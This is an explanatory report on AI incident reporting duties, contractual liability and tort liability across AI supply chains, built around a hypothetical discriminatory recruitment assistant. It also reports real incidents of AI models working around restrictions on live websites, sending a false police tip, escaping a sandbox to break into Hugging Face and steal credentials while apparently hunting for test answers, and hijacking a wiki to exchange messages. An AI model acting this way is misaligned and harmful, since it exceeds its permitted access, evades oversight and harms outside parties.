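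OpenAI can act against such a customer based on its signal, but the signal is weak evidence. If its filter were as accurate as the one in the calculation, eleven of every twelve signals would be false, and OpenAI couldn't read the conversations to tell which one was real. It would have to rely on repeated signals or ask the customer for the content. A customer with something to hide would refuse, but a law firm might also refuse because it owes its clients confidentiality.

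An independent reviewer, bound to secrecy and chosen in advance by both sides, could read the disputed conversations and tell the developer only whether they broke its policy. This would cost money and time, so it makes sense only for severe or repeated signals. For the recruitment assistant, the consultancy and the employer could name the reviewer in their contract and agree that neither can veto a review of its own conduct.

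## Reporting and handling an incident

Suppose the employer's monthly check reveals that the assistant has been rejecting applicants with disabilities. In three months it has scored 10,000 applications, 300 of which mention a disability. Recruiters shortlisted a tenth of the other applicants but only three of these 300. At the same rate, they would have shortlisted about 30. The recruiters saw low scores and confirmed the rejections.

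When an incident occurs, the companies have to stop the harm, keep the evidence, notify the next company in the chain, the authority and the people affected, and correct the fault, roughly in that order.

### Who can do each step

The employer can stop the harm fastest by switching off the ranking. The consultancy can disable the assistant for all its clients, and the cloud platform or the developer can cut off the model, but all three would first have to hear about the problem. Recruiters can then read the applications themselves for a while. About 110 arrive each day, and reading them takes five and a half hours at three minutes each.

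An engineer who suspects that the line about "steady progression" penalises gaps caused by illness will want to delete it at once, which could accidentally destroy evidence. The consultancy should first save the instructions, settings, model version and scores, and ask the platform to keep any logs it would otherwise delete. The employer needs its own record of who confirmed which rejection. IAPP's *The OpenAI TanStack incident* points out that a deployer must document what happened in its own environment, even when a supplier can describe what happened in the supplier's.

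The employer then tells the consultancy, which warns its other clients and asks the platform and the developer for help. Each contract should name a person to call. Otherwise, a client may have to appeal to its supplier on social media, as PocketOS's founder did.

Both the employer and the consultancy can report the incident to the authority, but only the employer can easily reach the 297 rejected applicants. The reporting rules in the EU AI Act don't require the employer to contact them. Applicants will be able to ask for an explanation of the assistant's role in a decision, but people who don't suspect discrimination are unlikely to ask. The employer should write to them anyway and offer to review their applications again, since the time limit for a legal claim may already be running.

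The consultancy or the developer then corrects the fault, depending on where it lies. In either case, recruiters have to reread the 297 applications, which takes about 15 hours. Before using the ranking again, the employer should test it on pairs of CVs that differ only in whether they mention a disability.

### Reporting duties and deadlines

The main reporting duties fall on different companies, and several are not yet in force:

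| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | To whom | How fast | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Legal deployer of a high-risk system | Serious incident | Legal provider first, then any importer or distributor and the national authority | Immediately | **Not yet in force:** 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Legal provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident with an established or reasonably likely link to the system | Authority of the country where it occurred | As soon as the link is clear, and within 15 days of awareness at most; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | **Not yet in force:** same dates as Article 26 |
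| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice, Commitment 9 | Developers of such models that signed the code | Serious incident involving their model | As for Article 55 | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary; supports Article 55 |
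| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | **Not yet in force:** 1 January 2027 |
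| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 33 | Organisation that decides why and how to use the data | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours from awareness, where feasible | 25 May 2018 |

Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident occurs when an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" matters here because the employer's recruiters confirmed each rejection. The draft guidance on Article 73 treats discriminatory loan approvals as incidents involving fundamental rights, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Discriminatory rejections of job applicants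 very probably count too.

The Act required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists it as a draft in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. Under the draft, for example, if nobody knows exactly where an incident happened, the provider reports it in the country where the deployer has its business, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

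The European Commission's *Article 73* allows a provider that can't yet explain an incident to file an incomplete report and complete it later. Companies may still hesitate, because the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. These can include a recall, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*.

Developers of models with systemic risk have a separate reporting form, which the Commission published on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* states that the form follows the code's incident commitment. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Under the code, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved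 the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The California law covers much rarer events. Its critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. They do not include job discrimination. The developer in the recruitment case also falls below California's threshold because it trained its model with 5×10²⁵ operations. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315.

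The GDPR deadline would apply if the assistant had emailed applicants' details to a stranger, but not if it had only scored them unfairly, because an unfair score is not a data breach under the GDPR. The employer would have to tell the data protection authority, and if the consultancy handled the data on the employer's behalf, it would have to tell the employer without undue delay. The duty is the same when the intruder is an AI agent with no human attacker behind it, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026).

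### A timeline for the rejected applicants

Suppose day 0 falls after 2 December 2027 and the assistant carries the consultancy's brand, so the consultancy is the legal provider and the employer is the legal deployer.

| Day | Who | What it must or should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Employer | Must suspend the ranking and immediately tell the consultancy, then the national authority |
| 0–1 | Consultancy | Should save the evidence, warn other clients, and ask the platform and the developer for logs and known failures |
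| 2 | Consultancy | Must have reported by now if the case is a widespread infringement |
| 4 | Consultancy | Finds in tests that the assistant probably caused the rejections, and must report at once |
| 11 | National authority | Must have taken appropriate measures, if the report arrived on day 4 |
| 15 | Consultancy | Must have reported by now, even if it still doesn't know the cause |

The 15 days are a maximum. If the consultancy has good evidence on day 4 and waits until day 15, it reports 11 days late.

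The two-day deadline for widespread infringements is easy to miss. Roughly, an infringement is widespread if it harms people in at least two EU countries other than the one where it took place and those where the responsible companies are established. An incident affecting 297 applicants could meet this test if the employer recruits across Europe, so the consultancy should ask on day 0 where the applicants live.

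It is less clear whose knowledge starts the 15-day period. Under Article 73, it starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, while Freshfields' summary of the draft guidance mentions only the provider. If the employer waited ten days before telling the consultancy, the report could be due either 15 or 25 days after the employer learned of the incident. The consultancy should count from the day the employer learned of it, and its contract should require the employer to call within 24 hours. If the employer can't reach the consultancy, the employer has to take over the provider's reporting duties.

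Before informing the authority, the consultancy must not alter the assistant during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. It can avoid this problem by testing changes only on a copy.

If the assistant carried the employer's name, the employer would file the Article 73 report itself and would need the consultancy's test results within days. The contract should therefore set a deadline for providing them.

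Until these duties apply, the two companies can write the same steps and deadlines into their contract.

### When the fault lies in the model

Suppose the tests show that the model itself, rather than the consultancy's instruction, causes CVs that mention a disability to score lower. The consultancy still has the same deadline, because it is still the legal provider of the assistant. But it now needs the developer's help to explain the fault or fully correct it.

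Schnurr notes that Article 73 requires the provider to cooperate with authorities but doesn't require the companies in the chain to cooperate with each other. The developer has to help with the investigation only if the written agreement under Article 25(4) requires it. That agreement should set a time limit for answers during an incident, such as three days, because an answer on day 20 would come too late for the report.

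The developer may also have to report under Article 55, because the Act presumes that its model has systemic risk. If the developer signed the code and learned of its model's involvement on day 5, it would have until day 20. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of fundamental-rights rules without setting a minimum number of victims, although the developer might argue that one employer's rankings are not serious enough. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that the law is not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be.

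The developer's deadline may never start, because the Act doesn't require the consultancy or the employer to tell the developer about the incident. Meyers and colleagues describe this as part of a wider gap. A developer whose model falls below the systemic-risk threshold has no specific duty to report serious incidents, even when people die. It and the companies that build on its model also have no duty to share information about serious incidents with each other. If the product isn't high-risk either, the Act requires only its legal provider to report, and only if the provider has reason to believe that the product endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

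Suppose 30 other firms have built recruitment tools on the same model. The consultancy has to inform its own clients when it corrects the assistant, but no company has to warn the 30 firms, whose tools may go on rejecting people with disabilities. Even if the model were capable enough for Article 55 to apply, its developer would have to report to authorities, not to its customers. National authorities must pass serious incidents on to the Commission, which might eventually see a pattern, but an email from the developer would reach the firms much sooner.

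Meyers and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because lawmakers wanted to spare developers of less capable models the work of monitoring all their customers' products, and to leave it to companies that can better tell whether the model or the product is at fault. This is a reasonable argument against requiring developers to look for incidents, but a weak one against requiring them to pass on a warning they already have, which takes little effort. On a cloud platform, the developer may not know who its customers are, but the platform can forward the warning.

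Schnurr proposes a shared database of incidents, as in aviation and cybersecurity. Until one exists, the consultancy can arrange some of this sharing by contract. The developer or the platform would promise to tell the consultancy about serious incidents linked to the model, including those at other customers, and the consultancy would promise to report its own.

### Incidents that the developer doesn't notice

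Most of the deadlines in the table start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors badly can be slow to report without missing any of them. Two developers were slow to notice what their own models had done in 2026.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

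In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police did not hear about it from Anthropic for two months and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam. A more convincing one could have sent detectives after an innocent person, and only the police could check whether anyone had acted on it. No duty in the table clearly covered the case, since nobody died or suffered serious harm. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing its findings, but a developer that lets a model use real websites should check the logs within days and contact the website's owner before finishing its wider investigation.

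In a more serious incident that summer, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They collected passwords and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. OpenAI thinks the models were looking for the solutions to their test. HSF Kramer reports that OpenAI learned of the problem only after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Hugging Face therefore had to investigate without help from OpenAI, which had the models' records.

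Even an incident this serious may fall outside a reporting law. LawAI, a legal research institute, says it is far from clear that the break-in triggered the incident-reporting duties in existing laws such as SB 53. Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable under that Act, but that similar incidents in future may not be.

### The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

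The European Commission first used its new enforcement powers in August 2026, when it asked leading developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents after incidents that summer, including, in Anthropic's case, Claude's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information.

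*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December it was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open that month or in January and lead to fines.

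The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. Lawyers quoted in the press doubt that the Commission's authority extends to them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission has some support in the Act's preamble, under which developers should report serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. The exemption also makes less sense when a test damages an outside company that never agreed to take part in the research.

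OpenAI's record shows that incident reporting remains uneven. In September, the Commission said OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems. OpenAI did report that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages, but the Commission would not say when it received the report. Its spokesman said such reports are "not just a tick-box", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without the filing date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". A fixed number of days, like those in the code, is easier to enforce.

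### What companies disclose to investors

Reports under the EU AI Act go to authorities, not to the public. In the US, companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about important risks in public filings. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how much these filings reveal about harm from AI. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare a company's filings from before and after.

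The companies themselves had reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). For half of the incidents, the filings never mentioned the type of risk. The filings mentioned it for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Companies that only used a system had warned of the relevant risk beforehand in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that only supplied one.

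The 1.7% is the share of known incidents that companies acknowledged in their SEC filings. It excludes reports to safety regulators, messages to customers and posts on company websites, so it can't show that companies hid the other 98%. The test for disclosure is whether an incident matters to investors, and many were probably too small to meet it. The databases depend on press coverage, and the study leaves out companies not registered with the SEC, including OpenAI and Anthropic. AI models did most of the labelling, though their labels closely matched a human's in a sample of 100 incidents.

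Even with these limits, the study shows that people harmed by an AI system can't rely on securities filings to learn about the harm. If the employer were a large company listed in the US, 297 wrongly rejected applicants would hardly affect its share price, so its filings might never mention them. The consultancy's report to the authority would not be public. The applicants would probably learn what had happened only if the employer wrote to them or a journalist reported it.

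## Dividing the cost of failure by contract

After stopping the harm and correcting the fault, the companies have to settle who pays. Suppose the wrongful rejections cost the employer €2,000,000 in settlements, legal fees and a repeated hiring round. The contracts the companies signed before launch mainly determine how much the employer can recover from the consultancy, and how much the consultancy can recover from its supplier. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of an expert statement on the law of England and Wales, describes contract as generally the main basis for allocating liability within an AI supply chain.

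### The terms that move a loss

A warranty is a promise about the product, for example that a career break alone won't lower an applicant's score. If the promise proves false, the buyer can usually claim damages without showing that the seller was careless. In a disclaimer, the seller declines to promise that the product is accurate or fit for the buyer's purpose.

A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. Many contracts also exclude whole types of loss, such as lost profits. Under an indemnity, one party promises to pay the other's losses from a stated kind of claim, usually one brought by a third party, and often takes over the legal defence. Indemnities frequently fall outside the cap, so the claims they cover can greatly affect how much a party owes.

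An audit right lets the employer inspect the consultancy's tests and logs. It doesn't itself shift any cost, but the employer may need those records to prove that a warranty was false. Insurance shifts the loss to a company outside the chain if the policy covers it.

None of these terms binds the applicants, who signed none of the contracts.

### The standard terms of two developers and a cloud platform

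Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each party's liability to "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". OpenAI's current agreement, dated 1 January 2026, also bases its cap on twelve months of fees, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* in ConductAtlas' archive of companies' terms. AWS's cap includes only payments for the services "that gave rise to the liability". All three companies' terms exclude liability for indirect losses and lost profits.

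| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, fees the customer owes | Indemnities, fees the customer owes |
| Claims the supplier covers | Intellectual property, for paid use and outputs | Intellectual property, for the service and outputs | Intellectual property, for its services and for outputs of listed Amazon products |
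| What voids the cover for outputs | A claim that arises from changing outputs or combining them with others' technology | Ignoring safety features; changing outputs or combining them with others' products | Failing to enable filters; fine-tuning that causes the claim |
| Claims the customer covers | Those about its data or breaches of the usage policy | Those about its own applications, content or breaches (May 2025 version) | Those about any use of the services |

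The indemnities cover claims such as copyright infringement, but not claims that an output was wrong, dangerous or discriminatory. None of these suppliers has promised to defend the consultancy if an applicant sues it over an unfair score.

Customers can easily lose even the copyright cover. OpenAI withdraws it if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features, or used the output "in combination with" products not supplied by OpenAI. Read strictly, the second condition could exclude almost any integrator, because integrators combine the model with other software. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower because it applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination.

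AWS covers customers against copyright claims over the outputs of its own listed products, without a cap, and added three products to the list in August, as ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows. But it classes other developers' models on Bedrock as "Third-Party Content" and doesn't list them. A consultancy that buys another developer's model through AWS therefore has to look for copyright cover in that developer's terms.

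Promises about quality are just as limited. Anthropic supplies its services and outputs "AS IS", and AWS uses the same phrase for its services. In its May 2025 agreement, since replaced, OpenAI went slightly further and warranted that its services would "conform in all material respects with the Documentation". That could help if a documented feature stopped working, but not if the model produced a biased ranking, because the same agreement disclaimed any promise that outputs would be accurate.

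These are default terms, and large customers can negotiate better ones in private. A customer that spends €40,000 a year probably can't.

### Why the integrator is exposed

The employer is paying €600,000 for an assistant built for its own purposes, so it can reasonably insist on promises about how well the assistant works. The consultancy may warrant, for instance, that the assistant will keep passing the test with 200 pairs of CVs. But the company that supplies the model has made no matching promise to the consultancy. If a new version of the model starts to penalise career breaks, the consultancy will be in breach of its warranty, although the supplier probably won't have breached its own contract.

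A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* calls the integrator's position between developers and clients the "squeezed middle". An integrator can try to disclaim liability to its clients, but it bears any remaining liability that it can't pass on. Both that paper and Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* observe that developers have been reluctant to offer detailed cover for what happens to their models downstream.

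Customers' indemnities to their suppliers can widen the gap. If the employer breaks Anthropic's usage policy by skipping the human review and an outsider sues Anthropic over it, the consultancy has to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment. AWS goes further and requires its customers to cover outsiders' claims about any use of its services, even if nobody broke a rule. Neither obligation has a cap, so the consultancy could owe its supplier more than it owes its client.

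Similarly, Anthropic accepts no liability for losses a customer suffers because its account is suspended. If the consultancy's account were suspended during a hiring round, the consultancy might have to compensate the employer for the delay and bear the whole cost itself.

### Splitting a loss of €2,000,000

Assume that the employer can prove its claim, that the consultancy can prove its own against its supplier (whichever company sells it access to the model), and that each contract has an ordinary cap. The consultancy's cap is its €600,000 fee, and the supplier's is a year's usage fees of €40,000.

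The employer recovers €600,000 and bears the remaining €1,400,000. The consultancy recovers €40,000 of what it paid and bears €560,000. The supplier bears €40,000. In general, if L is the loss, C the consultancy's cap and S the supplier's cap, and L is larger than C and C larger than S, then:

employer = L − C

consultancy = C − S

supplier = S

The employer therefore bears 70% of the loss, the consultancy 28% and the supplier 2%, even if the fault lies entirely in the model.

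The supplier may well pay less than that. With no warranty about accuracy, the consultancy may have no claim at all, and would then bear the full €600,000. The cap also depends on fees already paid, so if the companies discover the fault three months after launch, the consultancy can recover only the roughly €10,000 it has paid by then.

The parties can agree on a higher cap for particular kinds of failure, often called a super cap. The table shows the effect of multiplying the ordinary caps for safety failures:

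| Caps for safety failures | Employer bears | Consultancy bears | Supplier bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary caps | €1,400,000 | €560,000 | €40,000 |
| Consultancy's cap doubled | €800,000 | €1,160,000 | €40,000 |
| Consultancy's cap times five | €0 | €1,960,000 | €40,000 |
| Both caps times five | €0 | €1,800,000 | €200,000 |

Raising the consultancy's liability cap protects the employer, but it shifts the loss only as far as the consultancy. Even when the supplier accepts five times its usual liability, it pays only a tenth of the loss, because its cap is based on a small fee.

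A higher cap also doesn't let the employer recover types of loss that the contract excludes. If €500,000 of its loss were profit lost because posts stayed empty, and the contract excluded lost profits, the employer would bear that €500,000 in every row. With ordinary caps, the exclusion wouldn't change how much it recovers, because its other losses already exceed the cap.

The contract needs to define "safety failure", or the companies will argue about it after an incident. The consultancy and the employer could list the events that count, such as a failed repeat of an acceptance test, an unauthorised action, or a serious incident as the EU AI Act defines it. A higher cap for data breaches is a more common clause, but it would not cover an unfair score.

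### What signed contracts contain

The largest recent set of figures comes from Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report*. Common Paper publishes free contract templates and analysed 16,140 agreements that software sellers and buyers signed using them. Its latest figures cover the year to June 2026. Among the cloud software contracts, 99% set the liability cap as a multiple of the fees, and 96% set it equal to the fees.

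Exceptions to the general liability cap are becoming more common. In a year, the share of contracts with a higher cap for some claims rose from 4.1% to 6.9%, and the share with unlimited liability for some claims rose from 1.1% to 10.2%. The unlimited claims tend to be extreme ones such as fraud. By default, the template's higher cap covers confidentiality, privacy and security, and indemnities. An ordinary mistake by an AI system would usually fall under the general cap.

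Common Paper also found vendors adding clauses that make customers solely responsible for the accuracy of AI outputs. About one contract in five now contains a negotiated change specific to AI, up from fewer than one in 25 two years earlier. The sample is clearly biased because every contract started from the same family of templates and nearly all are under US law. The 16,140 contracts also include confidentiality agreements and agreements with early product testers.

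Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) found that terms specific to AI were rare among more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023. By contrast, 53% of Common Paper's recent contracts mention AI. Much of that difference may come from Common Paper's template, which includes a machine learning clause by default.

Older data suggest that AI vendors promise less than other software companies. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* uses figures from the contract-rating company TermScout, apparently from early 2025. Only 17% of the AI contracts warranted that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of ordinary software contracts. Caps on the vendor's liability were about equally common, appearing in 88% of the AI contracts and 81% of the others. Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts,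 so small differences mean little, but the gap in warranties is wide.

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents from nine providers of coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. The providers consistently made users responsible for checking the tools' output. Cursor, whose agent deleted PocketOS's database two months later, also required users to defend its parent company against claims over unauthorised use, broken laws or content they had submitted. Some of the 14 documents are consumer terms, so business customers may have better terms.

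Treude argues that this division suits a tool that a person supervises closely, but becomes less suitable as an agent does more on its own. OpenAI has kept the older approach. Its terms, updated in November 2026, make customers who use its agentic features "responsible for actions they take".

### The case for caps

One model serves many customers, so a single fault can harm all of them at once. Suppose the 30 other firms that built recruitment tools on the same model each pay the developer €40,000 a year and each have one client with the same loss as the employer. With the consultancy included, the 31 losses would total €62 million, while the developer would receive €1.24 million a year in fees.

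The risk that many clients suffer losses at once is a bigger difficulty than a high average cost. If each of a developer's 31 clients has a 1% chance a year of losing €2,000,000, the average loss is €20,000 per client, and the developer could cover it by raising its price by 50%. If the failures were independent, the chance of more than one in the same year would be only about 4%. But if they all come from one fault in the model, there is a 1% chance that all 31 clients claim together. The average loss is the same, yet the developer would need €62 million in reserve. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) raises the same concern for insurers, that AI could cause large losses for many policyholders at once.

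A developer also knows little about how much each customer stands to lose. The employer decides how much recruiters rely on the ranking, and a developer with unlimited liability would be insuring the employer against the results of that decision without knowing what it was. The developer would have to charge every customer enough to cover the riskiest uses, or refuse those uses. Small integrators would suffer most either way.

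### The case against caps

The developer is the only company in the chain that can retrain the model, and the cap leaves it with almost no financial reason to do so. Suppose a yearly test costing €100,000 would catch the fault before release. With a 1% chance of a €62 million loss, the test saves €620,000 a year on average. Under the caps, the developer's share of that saving is 1% of €1.24 million, or €12,400, so it would skip the test if liability were its only concern.

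Customers might also leave the developer after a serious failure, and regulators might fine it. These risks give it more reason to prevent a scandal that reaches the newspapers than a slight bias that nobody traces back to the model. The employer and the consultancy bear nearly all of the loss, but neither can see inside the model or correct it, so raising their share does little to prevent the fault.

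The argument about correlated losses is sound, but it justifies a limit on the developer's total liability rather than a limit of one year's fees for each customer. A developer could, for example, accept liability of up to €10 million for any single fault, shared among the customers it harms. Each of the 31 would receive about €320,000, eight times the usual cap, and the developer would still know the most it could lose. The argument is also weak where the developer knew about a fault and said nothing, because a warning could have prevented those losses. OpenAI's exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), might cover such a case. Anthropic lists no such exception, though the law may impose one.

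### Insurance and its exclusions

A consultancy that accepts a liability cap of €3,000,000 may not be able to pay that much. Farrer & Co's *Liability for AI in the supply chain* therefore advises buyers to ask whether insurance backs the supplier's warranties and indemnities. In Common Paper's sample, however, only 13% of cloud contracts required any insurance, and about 7% required cover for professional errors, which is probably the type most relevant to a faulty ranking.

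Even that insurance may not apply. State of AI's *AI in Client-Facing Contracts*, a guide that draws on law firms' summaries, describes an exclusion by the insurer Hamilton that removes claims "in any way involving" generative AI from professional liability policies. The guide also reports that another insurer, W.R. Berkley, has an exclusion for AI claims in policies covering directors and in those covering professional errors. By January 2026, according to the guide, several insurers wanted evidence of AI governance before renewing a policy. It is unclear how many policies contain such exclusions, so each company has to read its own.

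Hamilton's wording would plainly exclude the recruitment assistant. It could also exclude work in which AI played a small part, such as a report for which a chatbot only formatted the footnotes. A consultancy with this exclusion could promise the employer a high cap in good faith and then go bankrupt paying it, leaving the employer with most of the loss.

### Clauses to ask for

There is little official wording to copy. The EU's model clauses for public buyers deal with matters such as documentation and oversight, but leave liability to the rest of the contract. The AI Office had apparently not issued its voluntary terms for suppliers of high-risk systems by early December 2026. The companies have to write the financial terms themselves:

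| Term | What the employer should ask of the consultancy | What the consultancy should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The assistant passes the agreed tests at launch and after every update | From the supplier: the model matches its documentation, and no version changes without notice |
| Cap | A higher cap for listed safety failures | From the supplier: a higher cap for faults it knew about and did not disclose |
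| Indemnity | Cover for applicants' claims that result from the consultancy's instructions or tests | From the employer: cover for claims that result from skipped reviews or forbidden uses |
| Audit | Access to instructions, test results and logs after an incident | From the supplier: its test results on bias, or a third party's report on them |
| Insurance | A certificate and the text of any AI exclusion | From its own insurer: written confirmation that the policy covers the assistant |

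The audit clause has to specify what the audit covers. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI gave customers an independent auditor's report once a year on request, but the report was about security and would not have shown whether the model treated applicants fairly.

If the supplier refuses everything in the last column, the consultancy can still charge for the risk. With a 1% yearly chance of the €2,000,000 loss, the consultancy would lose an average of €5,600 a year under the ordinary caps and €19,600 under a cap of five times its fee. The employer could offer to pay the extra €14,000 a year, plus a margin for the uncertainty, in return for the higher cap. That is a good price for moving €1,400,000 of risk, but only if the consultancy or its insurer could pay the claim.

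## Liability to people who are harmed

Caps and indemnities divide a loss among the companies in the chain, but a contract does not usually bind people who never agreed to it. An applicant whom the assistant wrongly ranked low can claim her whole loss, however little the consultancy and its supplier have agreed to pay each other. Someone who accepted terms of use, such as an airline passenger or a chatbot user, may be in a weaker position. The applicant still needs a legal basis for suing each company, and the basis differs for the client, the integrator and the supplier.

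### The client and its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to the airline's real policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused the discount.

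In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had carelessly misinformed a customer and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

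This tribunal hears small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Nobody in the case asked who had built the chatbot, so the tribunal didn't consider whether a supplier should pay. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so the case doesn't show whether such terms could protect a company.

The employer in the recruitment case is in a similar position to Air Canada. EU equality law applies mainly to employers, and if an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. The employer's shortlisting figures for applicants with disabilities would probably be enough, but the applicant would first have to obtain them.

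A German case involved no separate client, because Google both develops the AI that writes the summaries above its search results and publishes those summaries. Some of them falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams because the system had confused the publishers with other companies, according to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026).

A Munich regional court issued an interim injunction against Google over its AI search summaries on 28 May 2026. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains the reasoning. Under German law, a search engine that only lists other people's pages is liable for their content once it has notice of an obvious violation. The court held that an AI summary is different because it combines sources into new statements that none of them contain. It found Google directly liable because Google introduced the system and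 controls its algorithms. *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the court also rejected the defence that readers can check the sources, which Google repeated in its response.

Vetrugno thinks the principle covers any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public. That may be too broad, because the court relied partly on Google's control of the algorithms. A shop that publishes answers from another company's model has introduced the system but controls much less of it. The Air Canada case suggests the shop would still be liable, at least to its own customers.

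### The integrator as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected for every one. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Mobley is Black and over forty, and he has anxiety and depression. He sued Workday for discrimination instead of suing the employers.

US discrimination laws apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let claims proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent. Mobley alleged that employers had let Workday decide whom to reject before the interview stage, a task employers traditionally do themselves. Lin saw no reason to treat this differently because software does the task.

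At the hearing, Lin described a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using the tool don't know this, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the vendor couldn't be considered the employers' agent, apparently no company would be liable for intentional discrimination.

If an employer uses a spreadsheet to remove all applicants over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent under this theory, because the program plays no part in the hiring decision. The same is true of an email provider that delivers the rejections.

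Under this test, the consultancy would resemble Workday, since its assistant scores and ranks applicants. The cloud platform is closer to the email provider. The developer is harder to place, because its model compares applicants but no employer has given the developer the job of choosing staff. Lin's order doesn't address suppliers of that kind.

Lin also dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, and the claim of intentional discrimination, because she found no facts suggesting intent. The remaining federal claims concern disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. Lin had to accept Mobley's factual allegations as true at that stage, so her order doesn't establish that the software discriminated against anyone.

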